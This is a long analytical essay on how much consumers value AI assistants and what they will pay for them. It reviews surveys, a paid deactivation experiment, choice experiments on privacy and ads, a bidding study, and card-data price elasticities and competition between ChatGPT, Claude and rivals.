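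Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hypothetical bias is a concern and offer two replies. The survey was anonymous, so people had less reason to give answers that would make them look good. Any bias was also probably similar in both waves, so the change over time should be more reliable than the level in either wave. The second reply is reasonable, but it is weakened because the earlier wave's date and median are uncertain.

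Their best evidence comes from earlier work on Facebook. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) compared hypothetical choices with experiments that paid people to give up Facebook for a period. It reports that the methods showed "convergent validity", meaning their results were broadly consistent.

A common way to give such an experiment real stakes is to ask each person for the lowest sum they would accept and then draw a price at random. If the price is at least as high as that sum, the person receives the price and loses access. If it is lower, they keep access and receive nothing. Exaggerating doesn't raise the payment, because the random draw sets it, and the person may miss a price they would have accepted. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when answering truthfully is in each person's interest.

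Such tests can be very large. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports an incentive-compatible experiment with 53,083 Facebook users, some of whom had seen no ads in their feeds for years. The team, which included researchers at Meta, found no significant difference between the value that users with and without ads placed on Facebook.

The Facebook results make it less likely that hypothetical answers about AI are meaningless, but they don't show that the answers are accurate. Most Facebook users had used the product for years when they took part and could guess fairly well what they would miss, whereas AI assistants are newer and change every few months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list a test with real choices as future work.

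### Paying people to stop using AI

The closest thing to such a test is an experiment from summer 2026, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day. They paid participants who completed their assigned period at a rate of $40 a week, or $80 for the two weeks and $5.71 for the day.

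A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations to detect use on a phone or another computer. For other assistants on other devices, the researchers relied on what people told them.

Most people who took the deal kept to it. Of the 306 people in the two-week group, 263 completed the final survey and 214 of these had complied fully, so at least 70% of the group went without AI for two weeks. This gives some reassurance that hypothetical bias doesn't explain most people's stated willingness to give up AI for $40 a week.

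The experiment provides much less information about the people who refuse, who determine the mean. Zhao and colleagues offered only one price and didn't set out to estimate WTA. Of the 7,900 people they screened, 2,895 (37%) were willing to accept $40 a week. Some of the 7,900 may have been screened out before answering that question, so the true acceptance rate could be higher. The Stanford curve implies that about 75% of users would accept the monthly equivalent, $173. Even if the 37% is accurate, the two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the Stanford sample included people who had used AI only once or twice, while Zhao's team was looking for daily users.

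The experiment mainly tested how going without AI affects people. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. Going without had no significant effect on their emotional state or working time, though the study didn't measure how much work they got done.

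The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended. People in the two-week group also reported using AI less than the others did, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use.

These results suggest that WTA may not match AI's effect on well-being, because a person's asking price reflects how bad she expects a month without AI to be. If she doesn't expect to call her sister more often, her price will overstate what she loses. But the experiment included only people who had agreed to stop using AI for $40 a week, and people who would refuse $500 for a month may have more to lose.

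In a much smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), 11 knowledge workers in South Korea avoided language models for four days and wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. They wrote 200 entries, but the researchers had asked each person for at least five a day, so the count doesn't show how often they would have missed the tools without that instruction.

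### Who answered

The online sample is a problem for the valuations, as it was for the share of payers. In March, 56% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national share. Education made no significant difference to valuations, but frequency of use made the largest difference, and people who do paid tasks on a website may well use AI more often than other AI users.

The researchers take the number of users from an outside estimate, but this doesn't correct the value per user. If regular users make up 44% of the sample but a smaller share of all AI users, $124.50 is too high for the 115 million people the researchers apply it to.

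Other omissions could make the answers understate AI's value. People increasingly encounter generative AI inside search engines and customer service, and respondents may not have thought of these when they considered giving up "AI tools".

### Comparing the surplus with what people spend

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that consumers receive most of the benefit from AI, because the $172 billion surplus is about twelve times their $14.2 billion figure for worldwide consumer revenue. They treat the worldwide figure as an upper limit on US consumer revenue.

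The $14.2 billion is a weak basis for the comparison. It is a forecast for 2025, not a record of sales, and the research firm Gartner published it in July 2025, before the March 2026 survey. It also covers spending on generative AI models by "end users", a term that normally includes businesses as well as consumers. The 2024 comparison had a similar problem. According to Marginal Revolution, Collis and Brynjolfsson compared their $97 billion with about $7 billion of US revenue from the generative AI products of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, all of which also sell to businesses.

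The payment records allow a rough check. If 5% of about 270 million American adults pay for AI, at an average of $46 a month, they spend about $7.5 billion a year. This is probably an overestimate, since the $46 includes design and automation tools. By this estimate, the surplus in March was about 23 times what American consumers spend.

Even after severe discounts, the surplus is larger than the spending. The blogger stevenc81, in *what ai is actually worth*, gives four reasons to discount the $172 billion surplus, but even a tenth of it would be about $17 billion. If every valuation is capped at $20 a month, someone who refuses $500 on principle counts for no more than someone who would accept $20, and the surplus is still $15 billion, twice what consumers spend.

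However, the companies have to pay for the computing power that serves both subscribers and free users, and the surplus estimate leaves out those costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out effects on other people and slower harms such as dependence on the tools or loss of expertise.

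## What people say they would pay, and for which features

Most people say no when asked directly whether they would pay for AI, but a different question can produce the opposite answer. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* reports a poll for ZDNET and Aberdeen Research in which 71% of US adults said they wouldn't pay extra for AI assistant features. Rev's *Consumers Value AI Over Netflix, But Won't Pay More* describes a survey of over 1,000 Americans in which six in ten said they would pay to keep their access to AI if free tools disappeared.

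### What happens if the answer is no

The two results can be reconciled because the surveys asked about different choices. The ZDNET poll asked all adults, including people who never use AI, about paying extra, and anyone who said no could keep using a free assistant. Rev, which sells transcription services, asked people to suppose that free assistants were gone. The user in the earlier example values the free tier at $50 a month and the paid version at $62. She could truthfully tell ZDNET's pollsters that she wouldn't pay $20 a month for a plan worth only $12 more to her than the free one, and tell Rev that she would pay $20 if there were no free tier.

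Of the people who told Rev they would pay, 40% would spend no more than $25 a month. So up to 36% of all respondents, about seven times the share of adults who pay now, are willing to pay more than the price of a standard plan. But OpenAI doesn't intend to remove its free tier. New England Public Media (2026) reports that Turley expects subscribers always to be a minority of ChatGPT's users, although he sees room to quadruple subscriber numbers from about 50 million.

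The 71% who refused to pay and the 45% who refused in an earlier poll don't show a trend, because the earlier question was about AI features on smartphones. EMARKETER nevertheless treats the higher figure as a sign of growing resistance.

In Britain, YouGov found that 21% of recent AI users would rather have "a paid or limited version" than see ads. YouGov summarised this as 21% preferring to pay, but the figure also includes people who would accept a limited free version. In a Forrester poll of a different sample, only 6% said they would switch to a paid tier to avoid ads.

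### From choices to dollars

In most discrete choice experiments, unlike the WTA survey with its single offer, each respondent makes several choices between described plans. The researchers vary the price and the features independently, which lets them estimate how strongly each one affects the choice. The usual model gives every plan a score:

score = sum of the coefficients of its features + (price coefficient × price)

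When there are two plans, the share of people choosing the first is Λ(first score − second score), where Λ is the same S-shaped function that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used. The price coefficient is negative, since people like a plan less as it gets dearer. The value of a feature in dollars is then:

WTP for a feature = feature coefficient ÷ (−price coefficient)

If freedom from ads adds 0.30 to a plan's score and each dollar of monthly price subtracts 0.05, freedom from ads is worth 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = $6 a month. The table compares two plans that differ only in ads and price.

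| Extra price of the ad-free plan | Difference in score | Share choosing the ad-free plan |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.30 | 57% |
| $4 | 0.10 | 52% |
| $6 | 0 | 50% |
| $10 | −0.20 | 45% |

On average, an extra $6 cancels out the appeal of having no ads. People may differ a great deal, so a company that charged $6 shouldn't expect everyone to buy.

Hypothetical bias distorts the price coefficient most. Respondents won't be charged, so they may give the price less weight than they would in a real purchase. If each dollar took away only 0.025, the same dislike of ads would be worth $12, and the dollar value of every other feature would double too. The ranking of features can therefore be right even if all the dollar amounts are too high.

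### Human reviewers, ads and training

In June 2026, Zou asked 1,999 American AI users to make six choices each. Each time, they could choose one of two hypothetical plans, or neither, for a task they already used AI for. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

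| Guarantee | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | little difference | little difference |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Keeping human reviewers out made respondents 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while each extra dollar made them about one point less likely. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the $11.20. Among the users most worried about their data, keeping reviewers out was worth more than $15, and a promise not to train on conversations was worth almost $7. Zou's explanation is that people mind an employer, contractor or official reading their words far more than they mind a model learning from them, even though public debate concentrates on training.

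OpenAI's cheapest personal plan without ads is Plus, which costs $12 a month more than Go. By Zou's estimate, avoiding ads is worth about half of that difference to an average user, and about a third of the $20 a month that a free user would have to pay for Plus. Stronger models and higher limits would have to be worth the rest. People can therefore dislike ads quite a lot and still tell Forrester that they wouldn't subscribe to avoid them.

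Together, the three guarantees are worth $20.63, about the price of a standard plan. That total is probably too high to predict what a private, ad-free assistant would sell for, because Zou left the "neither" answers out of the calculation. Omitting them would not bias the estimates if everyone had the same tastes, since in the model the odds between two plans stay the same whatever else is available. But tastes differ, and the people who rejected both plans were probably the ones who minded the price most or were content with a free tier. Without them, respondents look less sensitive to price than AI users really are, which raises the estimated value of every guarantee. Zou gives no estimate that includes them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

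Zou describes the amounts as relative valuations rather than market prices, which seems right. Zou works for Profound, a company that helps brands monitor how they appear in AI answers. Profound has an obvious interest in how users feel about sponsored content, though its interest in human review, the feature people valued most, is less obvious.

### Features that other experiments tested

Zou's imaginary plans didn't vary the main things that subscriptions add, such as higher limits, stronger models and agents. Other choice experiments come closer to testing such features. In *Choosing the Future of Learning*, 1,705 respondents made 12 choices between AI study tools that differed in nine ways, including cost, speed and depth of explanation. The two strongest influences on their choices were the accuracy of the answers and "subjective norm", which roughly means whether people who matter to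 the respondent approve of using the tool.

Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes an experiment in which Japanese consumers valued transparency above performance. One reason for caution is that respondents in an experiment see each feature spelled out. Someone who sees "transparent" on one option and not on the other may give it weight, even if they would never have looked for transparency on a pricing page.

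Demand also depends on what the assistant is for. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans about assistants for administration, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least. Privacy and personalisation changed demand, but the mode of interaction did not. Making the service free raised interest sharply, though less for friendship and romance. The researchers attribute this difference to a social drawback that a lower price can't remove. Respondents also rated other people's interest in such companions higher than their own. If embarrassment explains this, surveys understate demand for AI companions, whereas hypothetical bias usually leads people to overstate what they would pay.

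An experiment registered by Lee and Yang (2026), *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, should fill part of the gap. They planned to give about 5,000 US adults ten choices each between assistants that differ in performance, access conditions, provider and monthly fee. Half of the respondents would see only private companies' assistants, and the other half would also see one provided by the public sector. Respondents can always answer "None", and Lee and Yang plan to report the share who do so as one of their main results. They scheduled the fieldwork for January to April 2026 but have not yet published results.

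### Bidding for a personalised assistant

Another way to measure WTP is to let people use an assistant and then bid for it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM-X* with 530 people from 52 countries, all of whom had rated AI answers for a study two years earlier. In each of four rounds, participants talked to four assistants side by side without knowing which was which. They then bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each.

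The rules came from the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, the buyer's version of the random-price procedure for measuring WTA. The researchers would pick one assistant at random and compare the participant's bid with what the service cost to provide, which the bid couldn't affect. A participant who bid at least that much would get the subscription and pay the cost rather than the bid. Anyone who bid less wouldn't get the subscription or pay anything.

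As in the WTA version, people do best by bidding what access is worth to them. Suppose a week's access is worth $3 to someone. If she bids $5 and the price turns out to be $4, she pays $1 more than the access is worth to her. If she bids $1 and the price is $2, she misses the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to her. If she bids $3, she buys at $2 but not at $4.

The average bid was $2.96 a week, or about $12.80 a month, and the median was $2.50. Just under a fifth of bids were zero. The next table compares bids for the other three assistants with bids for the ordinary one, Meta's Llama model without further training.

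| Assistant | Difference per week | Difference per month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with adjustments for the individual | +$0.43 | +$1.86 |
| Trained on everyone's pooled ratings | +$0.33 | +$1.43 |
| Given a written description of the user | −$0.22 | −$0.95 |

Training on human ratings raised bids, but tailoring the trained assistant to the individual added only 10 cents a week, and this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Giving the assistant a description of the user, which is how commercial products usually personalise their answers, lowered bids. These assistants wrote shorter answers, and Kirk and colleagues found that adjusting for length removed much of their disadvantage in participants' ratings. The two trained assistants wrote longer answers and flattered users more, and participants also rewarded flattery in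 their ratings. Flattery may therefore explain part of a higher bid made after a few minutes of conversation.

Reliability mattered far more than personalisation. When an assistant failed to produce its first answer, the bid for it fell by $2.57, to almost nothing.

One large weakness of the bids is that nobody could buy anything. The instructions described a real sale, but Kirk and colleagues could not supply the subscriptions for technical and ethical reasons, as they told participants at the debriefing. People may well have bid as though their money was at stake, but $12.80 a month still looks too high. Three of the assistants used a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, as did the fourth for some participants. That model was much weaker than the free version of ChatGPT when the experiment ran in September 2025. Participants didn't know what they were bidding for, and a slider that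 ran up to $10 a week may have suggested that several dollars was a normal answer. These problems affect all four assistants in much the same way, so the differences between them are more informative than the average bid.

### Adding a plan with ads

The choice between free and paid plans also depends on what else is available. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026) asked 305 Americans to imagine that ChatGPT was introducing new plans. One group chose between a free plan and a $20 subscription. The other group could also choose a free plan with ads.

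| Plan | Share choosing it without the ad option | Share choosing it with the ad option |
|---|---|---|
| Free, older model, limited features | 66% | 18% |
| Free with ads, latest model, full features | not offered | 70% |
| $20 subscription, no ads | 34% | 12% |

Support for the subscription fell by about two-thirds, although its price and contents had not changed. Even among the 33 people in the second group who actually subscribed to an AI service, 18 chose the plan with ads and 13 chose the subscription.

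Rosendo-Rios and Shukla attribute this to the compromise effect, a tendency to choose the middle option because it feels safer than either extreme. But people who simply compared each plan's added value with its price would often have made the same choice. The plan with ads was free and offered the latest model, so it was better than the ordinary free plan in every respect except the ads. The $20 plan added little beyond the absence of ads and faster, less restricted access.

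When OpenAI introduced ads in 2026, it didn't offer its best model in return, so the experiment's results can't be used to predict how many subscribers ChatGPT will gain or lose from the ads.

A second experiment, with 302 people, added a $10-a-month plan with ads, similar to Go. People who didn't subscribe to any AI service gave it an average rating of 34, apparently out of 100, which was not statistically different from the 38 they gave the $20 plan without ads. They rated the two free plans at 53 and 55.

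Existing subscribers rated the $20 plan at 72 and both plans with ads at about 40. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla conclude that offering two plans with ads, rather than one, discourages subscribers from downgrading. But they had also made the free plan with ads worse than in the first experiment, with an ad after every search and no access to new features, and they asked people to rate the plans instead of choosing one. Any of these changes could explain why subscribers preferred the $20 plan.

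### From answers to purchases

The first of these experiments also lets us compare what people choose in a survey with what they already do. In the group without the ad option, 64 people didn't subscribe to any AI service, and 13 of them (20%) chose the $20 plan, although they could already have bought ChatGPT Plus at that price. By comparison, the share of all consumers paying in YipitData's panel rose by 2.4 percentage points in the year to August 2026, equivalent to about 4% of AI users.

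The question's wording probably explains part of the difference, because Rosendo-Rios and Shukla asked which plan people would prefer "if no other constraint was involved", and money is the main constraint on a purchase.

Simple polls also overstate how many people will pay. EMARKETER's *Consumers unwilling to pay for AI features* reports that 11.6% of iPhone owners surveyed by the phone-resale site SellCell in December 2024 were willing to pay for AI subscription services. Eight months later, 2.1% of consumers in the YipitData panel were paying. iPhone owners aren't typical consumers, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

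Survey answers are a poor guide to how many people will subscribe, and usually overestimate the number. They are more useful for ranking features. People care a great deal that an assistant works, gives accurate answers and keeps strangers from reading their conversations. They place a moderate value on avoiding ads, but probably not enough to buy a $20 plan for that alone. Personalization adds very little value, at least in the form Kirk and colleagues tested. Only real purchases can show how many customers a company would gain or lose by changing its price.

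Even a correct ranking may not predict what people buy, because buyers have to know what they are getting. More than 80% of the users Zou surveyed were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Around 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on what they typed. In Zou's regression, knowing this predicted the use of privacy tools better than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. The imaginary plans listed their policies on human review and training next to the price, so respondents didn't have to find out for themselves which plans offered privacy.

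## How buyers respond to price and to rival services

Subscribers to AI assistants seem very quick to leave when the price goes up. Egan and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about −4.6 from the card records that also produced the 2.9% figure, according to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026). Price elasticity is the percentage change in purchases for a one per cent change in price, so a rise from $20 to $22 a month could drive away between a third and a half of subscribers.

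Subscribers may still get a lot out of AI. Many of them could move to a rival or a free tier and lose very little, so no company can charge them close to what an assistant is worth to them.

### Telling a taste for AI from a taste for ChatGPT

Suppose card records show that people who pay for ChatGPT are much more likely than others to pay for Claude. They may simply like AI more than most people do, or the two products may be complements, meaning that having one makes the other more useful. Egan and colleagues point out that these explanations have different implications for competition. After a price rise at OpenAI, Anthropic would also lose customers if the products are complements, but would gain customers if the same enthusiasts are choosing between them.

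To separate the two explanations, the researchers built on a model that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007, in a study of whether a newspaper's website took readers away from its print edition. In simplified form, a model of this kind gives each subscription a value for each person:

value of ChatGPT = general taste for AI + taste for OpenAI + quality − (price sensitivity × price)

Claude has the same formula, with a taste for Anthropic in place of the taste for OpenAI. Someone who pays for both gets:

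value of both = value of ChatGPT + value of Claude + Γ

The last term, Γ (gamma), is the extra value of having both together. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes, because a person who already has one substitute gains less from adding the other. The model measures all these values relative to paying for neither, which includes using the free tiers.

One month of records can't separate a general taste for AI assistants from Γ, the effect of having one service on how much a person wants the other, because either could explain why many people pay for both. Following the same people over time helps separate them. If someone pays for ChatGPT in six months of a year and for Claude in six months, and having one makes no difference to how much she wants the other, the two subscriptions would overlap in about three months by chance.

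| Months in which she pays for both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 6 | Each makes the other more useful (Γ is positive) |
| 3 | Neither affects the other (Γ is zero) |
| 0 | One replaces the other (Γ is negative) |

The buyer spends a total of six months with each product in every row, so researchers can identify Γ only from the timing. They can identify her general taste for AI by comparing her with the many people who never pay for an assistant. She would show a taste for one provider if she stayed with it whatever its rivals released.

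Timing can mislead, though. A student might take out both subscriptions for the last three months of her thesis because she has more work to do. Her records would make the products look like complements even if either one would have been enough.

Egan and colleagues found that people vary widely in how much they want AI, but much less in which company's AI they want. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between people's tastes for OpenAI and for Anthropic, which would mean that taste for one company accounts for about 79% of the variance in taste for the other (0.89 squared).

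Subscribers could still have strong preferences in dollar terms. If people's valuations of each service had a standard deviation of, for illustration, $30 a month, the gap between one person's two valuations would have a standard deviation of about $14. Many subscribers would then stay with their favourite through a $2 price rise. The high correlation therefore doesn't prove that subscribers are sensitive to price. The evidence for that is the separate estimate of −4.6.

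The researchers also found that the services have become closer substitutes as their abilities have expanded and become more similar. A second subscription is worth most when it can do things the first can't, and there are now fewer of those things.

### What an elasticity of −4.6 means for a $20 plan

Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, reports that a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%. This comes from multiplying 10% by 4.6, which treats demand as a straight line. Elasticity strictly describes very small price changes, and for a 10% change the answer depends on the shape of the demand curve. If the elasticity stays at −4.6 as the price rises, the share of subscribers who remain is:

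1.10^(−4.6) = 0.645

The loss is then about 35%. The company would lose revenue in both cases.

| | Before the rise | After, straight line | After, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $20 | $22 | $22 |
| Subscribers | 100 | 54 | 64.5 |
| Monthly revenue | $2,000 | $1,188 | $1,419 |

For larger price changes, the predictions from a straight-line demand curve and a constant elasticity differ widely. Google has cut the price of AI Plus by 37.5%, from $7.99 to $4.99. The straight line predicts 2.7 times as many subscribers, and the constant elasticity predicts almost nine times as many. Neither is a usable forecast, especially as Google also removed its stronger models from the plan.

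The −4.6 figure is hard to estimate because prices have moved so little. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 since it went on sale in 2023, and the standard plans from Anthropic and Google cost almost exactly the same. Economists need prices that vary for reasons unrelated to product quality, and differences in sales tax between states are one possible source. Another approach is to assume that companies set the most profitable price and work backwards from their costs. With so little price variation, an estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions, however many transactions it uses. Nordqvist makes a similar point about the researchers' forecast of how much power companies will have over prices.

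### One company's price or everyone's

Demand for one company's plan should be more sensitive to price than demand for paid AI as a whole. If OpenAI alone raised its price, its subscribers could move to Claude or Gemini, but if every company raised prices together, subscribers could only pay more or stop paying.

Faisal and 凤凰网 both report the elasticity without specifying whether it applies to a single provider, but it most likely does. Egan and colleagues use price sensitivity to explain why individual companies have little power over prices, and a model of how competing companies set prices needs an elasticity for each company.

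If so, the elasticity for paid AI as a whole depends on where lost customers go. For companies in similar positions, the relationship is:

elasticity for all paid AI = elasticity for one provider × (1 − share of lost customers who move to a rival's paid plan)

| Lost customers who move to a rival's paid plan | Elasticity for all paid AI | Fall in subscriptions if every price rises 10% (straight line) |
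|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4.6 | 46% |
| 25% | −3.45 | 34.5% |
| 50% | −2.3 | 23% |
| 75% | −1.15 | 11.5% |

The simplest choice models leave out the general taste for AI, which is much stronger in some people than in others. They assume that people who abandon a product spread themselves over the alternatives in proportion to how many people already choose each one. In the card records, 2.4% of consumers pay OpenAI, about 0.5% pay only its rivals and 97.1% pay nobody. Such a model would therefore predict that only one in 200 of OpenAI's lost customers would pay a rival, which is hard to believe because they were just paying for an assistant. A model that includes differences in taste for AI predicts that many more of them would move to a competitor.

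### How a subscriber can value AI highly and still leave over $2

The second user in the earlier example valued the free tier at $100 a month and the paid version at $125. Suppose a rival sells a plan for $20 that he values at $124.

| | Value to him | His surplus at $20 | His surplus at $22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| His current plan | $125 | $105 | $103 |
| The rival's plan | $124 | $104 | $102 |
| The free tier | $100 | $100 | $100 |

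If only the subscriber's current provider raises its price by $2, to $22, he moves to the rival, where his surplus is $104 instead of $103. If both companies charge $22, he stays where he is. He would keep paying for AI until both prices went above $25. Subscription prices don't affect the $100 of value he gets from the free tier.

The elasticity also gives a rough idea of how much subscribers gain from a particular $20 plan, compared with their next best option. If a $2 increase is enough to drive away a third or more of them, many must have been gaining less than $2. The average gain works out as follows:

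straight line: $20 ÷ (2 × 4.6) = $2.17 a month

constant elasticity: $20 ÷ (4.6 − 1) = $5.56 a month

These figures are close to the $2.90 difference between subscribers and equally frequent free users in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the survey figure is a difference in medians and concerns the free tier, while the card estimate also counts rival services as alternatives. Still, answers to hypothetical questions and real purchases both suggest that the benefit of subscribing exceeds the fee by only a few dollars a month for a typical subscriber. The average user wanted $124.50 to give up AI altogether, so almost all of the value comes from having any good assistant.

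### How customers and companies divide the surplus

A company that sells one product and wants the highest possible profit should raise its price until the extra money from remaining customers no longer makes up for the customers it loses. This gives a standard formula:

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ 4.6 = 22%

On a $20 plan, the margin is $4.35 and the cost of serving a subscriber is $15.65. At that margin, if a company with 100 subscribers raised the price by 1%, or 20 cents, it would gain about $20 from those who stayed. It would also lose 4.6 subscribers who each brought in $4.35, or $20 in total, so neither a higher nor a lower price would increase its profit.

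The AI companies differ from this textbook seller in several ways, so the $15.65 is not a reliable estimate of what ChatGPT Plus costs OpenAI to run. OpenAI has a range of plans, and some people who leave Plus may buy Go, so it loses less from a price rise than the formula assumes. People who drop to the free tier still use computing power, though they may also bring in advertising revenue. And a company trying to win customers early may accept a margin well below 22%, or even a loss.

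In this textbook case, the company makes $4.35 per subscriber and the subscriber gains between $2.17 and $5.56, so subscribers get between 33% and 56% of the surplus from the plan. Egan and colleagues predict that consumers will eventually get a large share of the surplus from AI services, because growing competition between similar products will hold prices down.

Their prediction is about AI services as a whole, and adding up the gains from each plan separately understates their total value. The user above would lose only $1 of surplus if his current plan disappeared, since he could switch to the rival, and nothing if the rival's plan disappeared. He would lose $5 if both disappeared. When plans are closer substitutes, customers lose less surplus if one disappears, and competition lets them keep more of the plans' combined value.

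Providers also have to pay for training new models out of their margins, and that cost doesn't depend on the number of subscribers. If consumers get most of the surplus, providers may not earn enough from them to keep improving the product. Yumei Dou, founder of the investment firm InAI Capital, said that substitution caps the price of flat-rate subscriptions while usage per customer is surging (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). In the textbook example, a 28% increase in the cost of serving each subscriber would wipe out the margin.

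### Whether new models take customers from rivals

More people switch when a better model comes out. 凤凰网 reports that the share of users moving to OpenAI or Anthropic from another provider, or resubscribing, rose by about 25% in the month of a major release and by 23% in the month after. These are relative increases, so if 2% of a rival's customers normally switched in a month, a 25% rise would bring the figure to 2.5%, and most customers would still stay with their provider.

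Anthropic gained much more than that in early 2026. Its share of buyers tripled between January and April after it released Claude 4.6, according to Faisal. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports a much smaller rise of roughly 75% between January and June, based on data from Indagari, a research firm that tracks card purchases by about 28 million Americans.

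App store data suggest that launches bring new people into the market rather than prompting existing customers to switch services. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study described by the Robert H. Smith School of Business, covers seven assistants worldwide between May 2023 and December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and the study found little evidence that the leading assistants took business from one another.

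The app-store result can be reconciled with the card study, because people can install Claude for free without deleting ChatGPT, whereas a second subscription means a second monthly fee. Rapid growth can also hide switching. If ChatGPT gains 100,000 users in a month and loses 20,000 to a rival's new model, its total still rises by 80,000. The app-store result shows that AI companies have been able to grow at the same time, but it is weak evidence of whether their subscribers would leave over a price rise once growth slows.

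### How many people pay for more than one assistant

Egan and colleagues describe paying for more than one provider as common, though less so than it was. But in YipitData's records, only 13% of payers ever add a second AI product. YipitData's figure should be the higher of the two, because it also counts design and automation tools, while the card study covers only four providers.

The shares of consumers paying each company give a rough check on how many payers have more than one subscription. OpenAI's 2.4% and Anthropic's 0.5% already add up to the 2.9% who pay any of the four companies, so, rounding aside, Google and xAI can have paying customers only if some people pay more than one company. If Google and xAI had 0.4% between them, the four shares would add up to 3.3%, and about 14% of payers would have a second subscription. If they had 0.8%, about 28% would. The lower end of that range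 would be close to YipitData's figure.

The word "common" may also reflect a comparison with chance. Faisal reports that the researchers' "multihoming index" was high but declining. If people chose OpenAI and Anthropic independently, only about one payer in 240 would have both. If one in eight paid for two services, an index that measured overlap against chance would therefore be high, even though seven payers in eight had a single subscription.

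*Bango survey* (2025) found that Americans who pay for AI have about four subscriptions and spend $66 a month, and that 14% pay for eight or more. The median payer in YipitData's spending records spends $25. The survey may have counted subscriptions from work or AI features inside other products, and it probably attracted unusually keen users, so the spending records are a better guide to how many subscriptions people buy for themselves. The survey also found that most consumers want AI bundled with services like Netflix, but Bango has a commercial interest in that result because it helps businesses sell subscriptions in bundles.

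Many more people use several AI assistants than pay for several. In Zou's survey sample, 86% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 34% had used Claude, so at least 20% had used both. Jonathan Gropper, a lawyer who works on AI governance, told Lisa that advanced users keep several subscriptions and switch between them according to their strengths. That may well be true of heavy users, but most subscribers can pay for one assistant and use its rivals' free tiers for whatever it does badly. As those free tiers improve, a second subscription adds less, which would help explain why fewer paying users have one.

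### What developers and answer ratings show

Software developers also choose between models, and their purchases are easier to observe. Many use OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models from different companies through one connection and charges by the amount of text processed. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that new models on OpenRouter gain users quickly and that their usage levels off within weeks. Some releases mainly attract new users, while others mainly take demand from existing models, so a launch will probably not always produce the switching seen in the card study or the growth seen in the app stores.

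Fradkin also found that many apps on OpenRouter use several models at once. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most firms still concentrate their use on one model, though a growing share use more than one. They think firms are mostly experimenting with the additional models. Trying another model on OpenRouter doesn't require a second subscription, which may be why using several models became more common among firms while paying for several services became less common among consumers.

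Developers appear far less sensitive to price than subscribers. Demirer and colleagues estimate short-run elasticities just above one in size. At an elasticity of −1.1, a 10% price cut would raise usage by about 12% and leave total spending almost unchanged. Putting −1.1 into the margin formula would give a margin of 91%, which is implausible because companies that also consider future customers don't set prices by short-run responses alone.

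The two elasticities measure different decisions. A consumer either keeps a $20 plan or cancels it, while a developer can use a little less of a model each day. A developer may also have to test and adjust software before changing models, which takes longer than the period a short-run elasticity covers. The low elasticity for developers is therefore weak evidence against the card study's −4.6 for consumers.

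People prefer some models to others even when price plays no part. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used these votes to estimate which model traits people prefer. Models with better benchmark scores, stronger reasoning and room for longer inputs won more approval overall. People disagreed mainly about style, such as tone, length and formatting. These results fit the finding that buyers care about quality, and they suggest that people who favor a particular provider may partly be favoring its writing style. A rival could copy that style or let users choose it, so it probably gives a company little lasting protection from competition.

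### What would let companies charge more

Egan and colleagues acknowledge that a quality lead rivals couldn't match would give a company much more control over its price, because buyers who respond strongly to price also respond to quality. They expect competition to remain strong because the leading companies' models have so far converged. Their data end in April 2026, before the GPT-6 and Claude 5 generations, and nearly all the subscribers they studied had basic plans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now restrict or charge extra for their best models on $20 plans, so people who want those models may be less sensitive to price than the subscribers in the study.

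Some buyers already appear willing to pay more for a particular assistant. The New Consumer (2026) reports card data from the research firm Consumer Edge in which Claude had far fewer paying users than ChatGPT but much higher spending per user, with the gap widening. Claude's customers may strongly prefer it, or Claude may attract programmers and other heavy users who would buy a large plan from any provider.

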